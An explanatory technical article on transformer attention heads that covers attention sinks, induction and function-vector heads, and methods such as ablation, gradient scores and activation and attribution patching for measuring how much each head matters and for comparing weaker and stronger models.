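# Attention patterns in weaker and stronger transformer models, and how much each head matters

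## What are attention heads, and what does it mean for one to matter?

An attention head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models and many vision models. Each head moves information from some positions in the input to others. A large language model has hundreds or even thousands of heads, and Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that heads are the only part of the architecture that mixes information between positions. So when one model answers questions that another gets wrong, the heads are a natural place to look for the reason. Researchers have compared heads in small and large models, early and late in training, and before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Differences are fairly easy to find, but it is harder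 to show that they matter for performance, partly because a head can have a striking attention pattern and hardly affect the answer.

### From tokens to an attention pattern

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers whose values come from training. (A vision transformer does the same with small patches of an image.) The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a layer has an attention part, with several heads side by side, and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is a running sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written there. Elhage,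 Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running representation the residual stream. (Transformers also rescale the vectors at each layer, a step that simplified accounts leave out.)

Inside a head, three learned matrices convert the vector at each position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$, set against the key at position $j$, determines how much $i$ draws on $j$. The value at $j$ is what $i$ then receives. In symbols:

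$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dot products tend to be larger when the vectors have more entries. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave gradients too small to learn from, so they divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The middle formula is the softmax. Exponentiating makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes the row sum to 1. The full matrix of weights $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention pattern. In models that generate text, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

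This example uses invented numbers for the row for "sat" in the sentence "The cat sat". Let $d_k$ be 4 and the query at "sat" be (2, 0, 2, 0). Let the keys be (1, 0, 0, 1) for "The", (2, 1, 1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 0, 1, 1) for "sat". Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, which is 2, halves each dot product.

| Token | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
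| The | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| cat | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 | (0, 2) |
| sat | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to about 30.2, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 1.58). A fourth matrix, the output matrix, converts this short vector back to the full width of the model. The result is the head output, which the model adds to the running representation at "sat".

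Vaswani and colleagues wrote the last step as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results, which is why it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes. They also stress that the queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what gets moved, so two heads with identical attention patterns could write entirely different things.

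### A weight is not a contribution

A head's attention pattern, which can be drawn as a heat map, doesn't by itself show how much each input contributes to the head's output. Much research has read the pattern as a record of which inputs the model used, but Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explain that an input's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "The" and 0.1 on "cat". If the value vector at "The" has length 0.05 and the one at "cat" has length 2, then "The" contributes a vector of length 0.045 and "cat" contributes one of length 0.2, more than four times as long, although a heat map would suggest that "The" contributes more.

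They therefore measure the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the output matrix has acted on it. They tested this on BERT, a text-encoding model with 144 heads in its base version, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token that marks the end of each paragraph in BERT's input received very large weights but contributed little. For that token, the weight and the length of $f(x_j)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The correction therefore matters most for a few token types, but those types receive much of the attention.

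The length of a head's output vector is also an imperfect measure of how much the head matters. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector may lie in directions that later layers don't use. To find out how a head affects the answer, researchers need to intervene, for example through ablation, which removes the head's output and measures how much worse the model performs.

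Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. They found that the weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of word importance, and that very different weights often gave almost the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one example at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that a second explanation does not rule out the first.

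### Induction heads, function-vector heads and attention sinks

Some heads behave consistently enough to have names. An induction head, for example, continues repeated sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises the model's score for the attended token. The paper tests for both properties on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases are no help. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends from the second "cat" to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the position after it.

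Researchers find function-vector heads by their causal effect. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings, and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they summed the outputs of the ten heads with the largest average effect into a single "function vector". Adding that vector to prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks. The test included only questions that GPT-J already got right when given ten examples.

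Researchers partly choose how many such heads to count. Todd and colleagues took 20 heads in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 100 in the 70-billion version, roughly in proportion to the total, so the larger count is not a finding about larger models. The method also does not work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) applied it to newer models, with up to 80 heads, and could not get function vectors to induce tasks in prompts without examples in the Gemma 3 family.

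An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention and passes on little information. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token on a typical prompt. The softmax is probably a large part of the cause, because it makes each row of attention weights sum to 1 even when no token holds anything useful for that head. Barbero and colleagues also describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe when one comes just before the current token. Otherwise, it attends to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest, so the head writes very little. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) report experimental support for the softmax's role in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. No sinks appeared when they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention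 whose weights need not sum to 1.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how attention sinks form in the common design that rescales vectors before each layer. A few early feed-forward blocks make some entries in certain tokens' vectors extremely large. Rescaling then makes these vectors nearly identical, whatever the prompt, and heads whose queries align with the resulting key give it high scores.

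A sink can still contribute more than "very little" suggests. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured the first token's value vector in five models and found median lengths of 0.05 to 0.30 times the typical length in the same head. At the top of that range, a sink that receives 0.8 of a head's attention contributes 0.24 of a typical value length, while all the other tokens together contribute at most 0.20 if their value vectors are of typical length. The better reason to call a sink uninformative may be that its contribution hardly changes from prompt to prompt, so it gives later layers little information about the prompt. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis arguing that sinks encode global information that affects what a model generates. This seems at least possible in vision-language models, where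 sinks also fall on image patches and not only on a fixed first token.

Some of these labels are better evidence than others that a head matters. The label "sink" describes where attention goes and how little the head retrieves from there. Induction heads are identified by their attention and direct output on random sequences, which doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose without them. Function-vector heads do have a measured effect on answers in the tasks researchers used to find them.

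### What makes one model stronger than another

A stronger model is one that scores higher on a stated measure, whatever the cause. The cause matters a great deal when comparing a weaker model with a stronger one, because it affects what else can differ between them.

The obvious way to compare weaker and stronger models is to use different sizes of the same model. Llama 2 comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all trained on 2 trillion tokens. The larger versions also have more layers and more heads per layer. Todd and colleagues list 32 layers of 32 heads, 40 layers of 40, and 80 layers of 64. The fifth head of layer ten in one version has no particular relation to the fifth head of layer ten in another.

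Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive points in training, avoids that problem because each head keeps its position. But a later checkpoint has been trained on more data and has improved at many things at once. If a head forms while an ability improves, the head may have caused the improvement or only coincided with it. Olsson and colleagues describe their own evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

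Post-training is the further training, on worked examples or by reward, that follows a model's initial training on text. It also keeps the architecture and starts from the base model's weights. Gu and colleagues measured the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In Llama 2 7B, the share was 92.5% in the base model and 92.9% in the chat version, while in Mistral 7B it fell from 97.5% to 88.3%. Comparing a base model with its chat version doesn't control for data, training objective or prompt format, which all change together. The two models also write different answers, so attention measured over those answers covers different tokens.

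Pairs of models with different architectures are even harder to compare. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, compared BERT with two successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a 12-layer and a 24-layer size. DeBERTa generally did best and BERT worst. However, DeBERTa includes positional information in the attention calculation, which itself changes the patterns, and the three models were also trained differently. Varying only the training data can also leave the cause unclear. When Gu and colleagues trained small models on less text, sinks disappeared and the models also overfitted, so either the shortage of text or the overfitting could have removed the sinks.

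Attention weights also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network from eight random starting points. On a sentiment dataset the attention weights barely changed, but on a set of hospital records the weights for patients without diabetes varied so much that they looked close to arbitrary. A difference in attention between a weak and a strong model therefore means little unless it is larger than the differences that come from retraining the same model.

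Attention can also change a great deal while performance gets slightly worse. Gu and colleagues raised weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, from 0.1 to 0.5 in their small models. The share of heads with a sink more than doubled, from 18% to 41%, but the models became slightly worse at predicting text (validation loss rose from 3.73 to 3.80). Anyone comparing weaker and stronger models therefore needs to ask both whether the stronger models attend differently and whether the heads that differ are responsible for the better performance.

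## How is a head's importance measured?

Researchers measure a head's importance by changing its output and recording how the model's performance changes, or by using gradients to estimate that change. The measures differ in what replaces the head's output and in which other heads are active, so they can rank the same heads differently without any of them being wrong.

An invented model with three heads makes the differences easier to see. Heads A and B do the same job, and either can do it alone. Head C does a different job. The model's loss, a measure of its errors on which lower is better, depends on which heads are missing:

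| Missing heads | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| A only, or B only | 1.0 |
| C only | 1.5 |
| C and one of A and B | 1.5 |
| A and B | 2.0 |
| A, B and C | 2.5 |

### Removing one head at a time

Zero ablation sets a head's output $o_h$ to zero at every position and measures how much the loss rises:

$$\Delta_h = L(o_h \to 0) - L(\text{full model})$$

In the example, A and B each score 0 and C scores 0.5. The zeros are correct, because removing either A or B alone doesn't hurt the model's performance. But removing both gives a score of 1.0, twice C's, so A and B are not both dispensable. Zero ablation of one head measures how much the model depends on that head while all the others are working. Later layers can also compensate for a missing head within the same forward pass, which lowers its score further. Zero ablation takes one run over the test data for each head, plus one for the full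 model.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of inputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of the field, presents it as a way to avoid internal states that never occur in normal operation. Unlike removing the output entirely, mean ablation measures only the part of a head's contribution that varies with the input, which seems closer to what most people mean by a head doing something. Suppose head C writes exactly the same vector on every input. Removing that vector could raise the loss by 0.5, because the later layers learned to work with it in place. Mean ablation would give C a score of 0, because the average is the same as the usual output. The two methods could most obviously disagree on heads that spend nearly all their attention on a sink.

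A related test keeps the head but replaces its attention pattern with a constant one, which shows whether the pattern needs to adapt to the input.

### Michel and colleagues' ablation experiments

Much of the work on head importance goes back to Michel, Levy and Neubig's *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, set to 1 to keep the head or 0 to remove it, and tested two trained models without retraining them.

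One model was the large English-to-French translation model from Vaswani and colleagues' original design. It has three kinds of attention: within the source sentence, within the translation so far, and from the translation back to the source. Each kind has 96 heads, in six layers of 16. The other model was the 144-head version of BERT, further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

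Removing single heads had very little effect. Of the 96 heads that work within the source sentence, only eight changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and in four of those cases quality improved. The largest drop was 0.53 points from a baseline of 36.05 on BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. Removing most of BERT's heads one at a time also made little difference to its accuracy.

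They then removed all but the best head in one layer at a time, leaving the other layers intact. In BERT, accuracy fell by at most 0.96 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. One head was also enough in most layers of the translation model, but in the last layer of attention from the translation to the source, keeping only one lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

Choosing the best head on the test data makes the result look better than it should, so they repeated the experiment with heads chosen on separate data. The change was still not significant in any BERT layer, but it was significant in half of the translation model's layers, and the worst layer now lost 18.89 points. The answer to the title's question is therefore often no for a single layer, which is a much weaker claim than that one head per layer would be enough for the whole model.

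Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head removals on text from a different domain to check whether the same heads mattered. The heads with the largest effects tended to be the same, and the correlation between the effects on the two datasets was above 0.5 for both models.

### The gradient score

Testing every combination of heads is impractical, so Michel and colleagues needed a quick score to decide which heads to remove together. They used the sensitivity of the loss to each mask variable, averaged over inputs $x$:

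$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,o_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial o_h(x)}\right|$$

The second form follows from the chain rule. The mask multiplies the head's output, so lowering the mask slightly scales that output down. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mask is therefore the dot product of the output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. One forward and one backward pass on each input give the scores for every head, so scoring is no slower than training on the same data.

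The absolute value in the gradient score stops effects of opposite sign from cancelling. Suppose the loss changes linearly as a head is turned down, and turning it off completely raises the loss by 0.2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest. The average change in loss under zero ablation is 0, but the gradient score is 0.2. The gradient score therefore measures how strongly a head affects the loss, so a harmful head can score as high as a useful one.

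To apply the score to the three-head model, one has to say what happens when a head is only partly on. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the heads, from 0 to 1. The simplest formula that matches the table of losses is

$$L = 1 + (1-a)(1-b) + 0.5(1-c)$$

The derivative with respect to $a$ is $-(1-b)$, which is 0 when B is fully on. Likewise, the derivative for B is 0 when A is fully on, and the derivative for C is −0.5. The gradient scores in the full model are therefore 0, 0 and 0.5, the same as for zero ablation. A pruning procedure that ranked the heads once would delete both A and B before C. If it recalculated the scores after deleting A, B's score would rise to 1.0 and the procedure would keep B.

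Even this agreement with zero ablation depends on the formula. If the last term were $0.5(1-c)^2$, every loss in the table would stay the same, but C's gradient score would be 0 because the loss would be flat near full strength. A gradient describes the effect of small changes in a head's strength, so it can miss the effect of removing the head entirely.

Michel and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer and removed heads from the lowest score up, in steps of 10% of the total. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply after that. On other tasks, the limit for BERT was about 50% or 60%. The effect also depended on the kind of attention. The translation model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads that attend within the source sentence, or within the translation, but removing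 more than 60% of the heads that connect the two was catastrophic.

Removing heads in order of gradient score also worked better than removing them in order of their individual ablation effects, even though ablation directly measures the effect that the gradient only estimates. One likely reason is that most single-head effects were too small to distinguish from noise, so the ablation order was partly arbitrary.

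A final experiment compared weaker and stronger checkpoints of one model, a smaller German-to-English translator with eight heads per layer. After one or two passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, which suggests that the heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onwards, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed, so importance had become concentrated in fewer heads as the model improved. The experiment covered only one small model, and each checkpoint's drop in performance is measured relative to its own score before pruning.

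The gradient score has since outperformed random choice at picking which heads to remove. In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) trained 48-head transformers on 40 tabular datasets and removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first gave the best result in 116 of the 160 cases (72.5%), compared with 33 (about a fifth) for random removal and 11 for removing the highest-scoring heads first. Each order had two results per case, one from a model trained with an adjustment to head strengths and one from a model trained without it, so chance alone would make each order best in about a third of the cases.

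### Activation patching

Ablation shows whether a head affects performance in general. Activation patching tests whether it carries the information that separates two particular prompts. A researcher might pair "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "The Colosseum is located in", run the model on both, and copy one head's output from one run into the other. *HydraHead* (2026) describes the usual way to score the answer, the logit difference:

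$$m = z[\text{Paris}] - z[\text{Rome}]$$

A logit $z$ is the model's raw score for a token before the softmax converts scores into probabilities. If copying the head's output from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run greatly lowers $m$, the head was carrying information about which landmark the prompt named.

The copying can go in either direction. *HydraHead* puts outputs from the altered prompt into the run on the original prompt. Todd and colleagues did the reverse to find function-vector heads. The choice of direction can reverse the ranking of heads. Suppose the outputs of A, B and C on the altered prompt are as useless as no output at all. Copying one head's altered output into the original run raises the loss by 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. Copying one head's original output into the altered run lowers the loss from 2.5 to 1.5 for A or B, but only to 2.0 for C. C therefore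 goes from the most important head to the least.

Both results are correct. Damaging a head tests whether the model needs it while the other heads are working, and restoring a head tests how much that head can recover when the others are not. Anyone who claims that a stronger model has "more important" heads of some type therefore needs to state the direction of patching as well as the method.

### Attribution patching

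Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every head. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so testing them all on 200 prompts would take more than a million passes. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient instead. If $a$ is the head's output in one run, $a'$ is its output in the other, and $M$ is the score for the answer, the true effect and the estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

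According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), computing $\hat\Delta$ for every head takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads there are. Michel and colleagues' gradient score, $I_h$, is the absolute value of $\hat\Delta$, averaged over inputs, when the replacement output $a'$ is zero and $M$ is the loss.

The estimate is exact when the score changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$. In the first formula for the three-head model, the loss is linear in each head's strength, so attribution patching gives the same numbers as activation patching in both directions. With the squared term for C, the true effect is 0.5, but the estimate is 0 when starting from C fully on and 1.0 when starting from C fully off.

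Attention is one source of curvature. *AtP* (2024) points out that a linear estimate is especially poor when the softmax is saturated, so that one token already receives nearly all the weight. With two tokens whose scores differ by 7, the higher-scoring token has a weight of about 0.999. If a patch to a query or key made the scores equal, the weight would fall to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.006 because the softmax is so flat at the starting point. *AtP* addresses this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the model.

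When researchers patch a head's whole output, they intervene after that head's softmax, so this particular error doesn't arise. The problem then lies further on. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from the way later parts of the network respond to the patch. They add a term for that curvature:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

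$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, and computing the extra term takes one more backward pass. For the squared version of head C, starting from fully off, the first term gives a fall in loss of 1.0 and the second adds back 0.5, for a correct total fall of 0.5.

The correction gives mixed results in real networks. For the five most important heads in GPT-2, on a task that requires the model to work out which of two people receives something, it reduced the average error from 18% to 12% of the range of true effects. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 3%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction on the same task raised the error from 22% to 47% because the patch was too large for the second-order formula, but five steps brought it down to 18%. On factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, even five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

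### How closely does the fast estimate match the slow one?

The largest direct check of attribution patching comes from *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), which compared heads with recordings of human brain activity. The task was to complete an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B, with words in place of the letters. For activation patching, the researchers scrambled the pattern, replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They did this for every head in Llama 3.1 70B and compared the results with the estimates from attribution patching.

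The Pearson correlation, which compares effect sizes, was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only ranks, was 0.60. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

Suppose ten heads have true effects of 100, 80, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the fast method gets the first four right but reverses the last six, estimating 100, 80, 8, 7, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The Pearson correlation is 0.997, because the two large effects dominate it and errors of a few units hardly change it. The Spearman correlation is only 0.58, because it uses ranks, so swapping the fifth and tenth heads counts as much as swapping the first and sixth would. Both lists have the same top two heads and the same top four.

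Something similar probably happens in the Llama model, where a few heads have large effects and thousands have effects close to zero. However, the Spearman correlation of 0.60 implies a fair amount of agreement further down the ranking too. It would be below 0.1 if the fast method had found the top 150 heads and shuffled the other 4,970.

Attribution patching therefore picked out the most important heads on this task well but ranked the minor ones poorly. A correlation across all heads between importance and another property, such as attention entropy, depends heavily on those minor heads. Pinier and colleagues caution that the full rankings are not interchangeable and that a check in one model doesn't establish the same accuracy in the 16 others they studied.

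Zhang and Wang's results support that caution. They measured how many of the ten heads with the largest true effects also appeared in the top ten by attribution patching:

| Model | Task | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Identifying the recipient | 93% |
| GPT-2 | Completing with a larger number | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Identifying the recipient | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual recall | 40% |

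The task made more difference than the model in these cases. But Zhang and Wang swapped names in the prompts for the recipient task and inserted a random token in the prompts for the others, which may explain part of the gap.

Attribution patching can miss an important head even when it agrees well with activation patching overall. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th on the recipient task by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The corrected estimate raised it to 12th. A sensible compromise is to score all the heads with attribution patching and then run activation patching on a generous shortlist, although the shortlist could still leave out a head whose effect is underestimated this much.

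### Learning which heads to keep

Another approach is to give each head a gate, which can close to remove the head, and train the gates to keep the loss low while using few heads. For gates that are either open or closed, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(g) + \lambda \sum_h g_h$$

where $g_h$ is 1 if the head stays and 0 if it goes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each head kept. A count of open gates moves in whole steps and has no useful gradient, so in practice researchers train a smooth version of it. Voita and colleagues used this approach on translation models at about the same time as Michel and colleagues' work. It searches for a small set of heads that work well together. One training run covers all the heads, but only for one value of the penalty.

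In the three-head model, keeping every head costs $1 + 3\lambda$. For any penalty $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5, the best choice is to keep C and one of A and B, which costs $1 + 2\lambda$. The gates will therefore keep C and, by chance, either A or B. The one they keep looks essential and the other looks useless, although both do the same job. For a penalty between 0.5 and 1, the best choice is to keep only A or B, at a cost of $1.5 + \lambda$, which removes C even though single ablation ranked it first.

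Kadem and Zheng also note that the result depends on the strength of the penalty and on the optimisation procedure. If the gates keep different heads in a weaker model and a stronger one, the difference may therefore reflect only how training broke ties between similarly useful heads. Repeating the gate training from several random starts would show how much of the difference is arbitrary. If the other parameters train along with the gates, the result describes what the model could learn to do with fewer heads rather than which heads the original model was using.

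### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Kadem and Zheng mention their use for dividing credit among a model's input features, and the same formula works for heads. Start with no heads, add them one at a time in a random order, and record how much the loss falls when head $h$ joins. The Shapley value is the average fall over all possible orders:

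$$\phi_h = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{h\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[L(S) - L(S \cup \{h\})\bigr]$$

$N$ is the full set of $n$ heads, $S$ is the set of heads added before $h$, and $L(S)$ is the loss when only the heads in $S$ are active. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the heads in $S$ come before $h$.

Three heads, A, B and C, can be added in six orders. A comes before B in three of them and lowers the loss by 1.0 each time. In the other three, B has already made that reduction, so A adds nothing. A's average is therefore 0.5, and so is B's. C lowers the loss by 0.5 in every order, so its average is also 0.5. The three averages add up to 1.5, which is the difference between the loss with no heads and the loss with all of them.

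Shapley values account for the joint importance of A and B, which single ablation misses. However, they give all three heads the same score, even though removing A does not reduce performance and removing C reduces it by 0.5, so they are a poor guide to which head to prune next. They also average a head's effect over many sets of remaining heads, most of which leave a real model badly damaged. A head's usefulness in a damaged model may have little to do with its role in the intact one.

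An exact calculation is also impractical because it needs the loss for every possible set of heads, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets for BERT's 144 heads. Sampling random orders of the heads is feasible, but it gives only an estimate, and each order still takes 145 evaluations.

### Do the measures agree?

The three-head model shows how far the measures can disagree when every number is exact:

| Measure | A | B | C |
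|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation of one head | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient score at the full model | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Activation patching, damaging one head | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Activation patching, restoring one head | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Learned gates, penalty below 0.5 | one of A and B stays | one of A and B stays | stays |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Redundancy causes all of the disagreement here. If B did not exist, every numerical measure in the table would give A 1.0 and C 0.5. Measures that test a head while the others are working will therefore tend to underrate heads with a backup. If stronger models had more backups, their heads would look less important individually, even if the models depended on them just as much collectively.

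How much the measures disagree in real models is less clear, and some of the published figures are unreliable. Kadem and Zheng report that across BERT's heads, gradient-based scores had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with ablation, and two other methods had correlations of 0.35 and 0.41. They credit the gradient figure to Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), but Serrano and Smith did not study BERT. They tested text classifiers with recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders or no encoder, and listed multi-head attention among the variants they had left out. Kadem and Zheng also credit Michel and colleagues with showing that 70–90% of BERT's heads can be removed with minimal loss, but the figure in the original paper is 40–60%.

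Serrano and Smith compared ways of ranking the items that a single attention layer attends to. They removed items from the top of each ranking until the classifier changed its decision, reasoning that a good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually beat a random order, but ranking by gradient often did better. In every model with an encoder, test cases where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

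## How are the attention patterns of two models compared?

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in another. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads, along with their slices of the output matrix, leaves the layer's output unchanged. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, using a score calculated from each head's attention that helps to detect false statements. On the same false token, the scores at matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. For example, head 13 of layer 30 had nearly the highest score in Llama and a score close to zero in Mistral.

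Layers have a fixed order, but they can't simply be matched by number when models differ in depth, because layer 10 is near the end of a 12-layer model and near the start of an 80-layer one. Models can also split the same text into different numbers of tokens, which makes their attention patterns different sizes. In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) merge tokens into words to solve the size problem. They add up the attention that the parts of a word receive and average the attention that those parts give out, so each row still sums to 1. For models of different depths, they divide each model's layers into quarters and compare those.

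The heads of two models have no built-in correspondence, so researchers either compare summary statistics, which don't require pairing heads, or match each head to the most similar head in the other model.

### Summary statistics

Two common statistics describe how spread out a row of attention is and how far back it reaches. For the token at position $i$, the attention entropy and the attention distance are

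$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}, \qquad D_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(i-j)$$

In the earlier example, "sat" gave weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to "The", "cat" and itself. The entropy of these weights is 0.83, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three equal weights. The average distance, weighted by attention, is 0.09 × 2 + 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.85 tokens. Averaging each measure over rows and texts gives a value for each head, and averaging over heads gives one for a layer or a whole model.

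The maximum entropy rises with the length of the text, from 1.10 for three tokens to 4.61 for a hundred, so the two models should be compared on the same text. Even then, a model that splits words into more pieces tends to have longer attention distances in tokens. Entropy also ignores which tokens get the attention. If "sat" gave 0.67 of its attention to "The", 0.24 to "cat" and 0.09 to itself, the entropy would still be 0.83, but the distance would rise to 1.58.

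Other statistics measure the share of attention that goes to particular tokens. To find heads that look at the previous token, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, calculates

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives from token $i$ to the token before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. A score of 1 means that the head looks only at the previous token. The share of heads with a sink, which Gu and colleagues measured, is another statistic of this kind, known as the sink rate. Its cutoff of 0.3 can distort comparisons, because a head whose attention to the first token goes from 0.29 to 0.31 raises the rate and one that goes from 0.31 to 0.95 does not.

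Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two patterns directly. For two rows of attention, $P$ and $Q$, it measures how far each is from their average, $M$:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The result is 0 for identical rows and about 0.69 for rows that attend to no tokens in common. For the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is 0.37.

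Gao and colleagues compared versions of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, using what they call Jensen-Shannon divergence. But their printed formula compares each row with the other instead of with the average of the two, so it has no upper limit. It gives 1.76 for the two rows above. For the rows (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), it would give 6.89, while the true Jensen-Shannon divergence would be only 0.69. If their code follows the printed formula, tokens that receive almost no attention could have a large effect on the results.

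They also dropped the start token and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. This is reasonable if the start token is only a sink, but it magnifies the other weights. If 80% of the attention goes to the start token, every other weight becomes five times as large.

A more basic problem is that they averaged the heads' patterns before comparing models. Suppose one model has a head that looks only at "The" and another that looks only at "cat", while both heads in a second model split their attention equally between the two words. The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both models, although no head in one resembles any head in the other.

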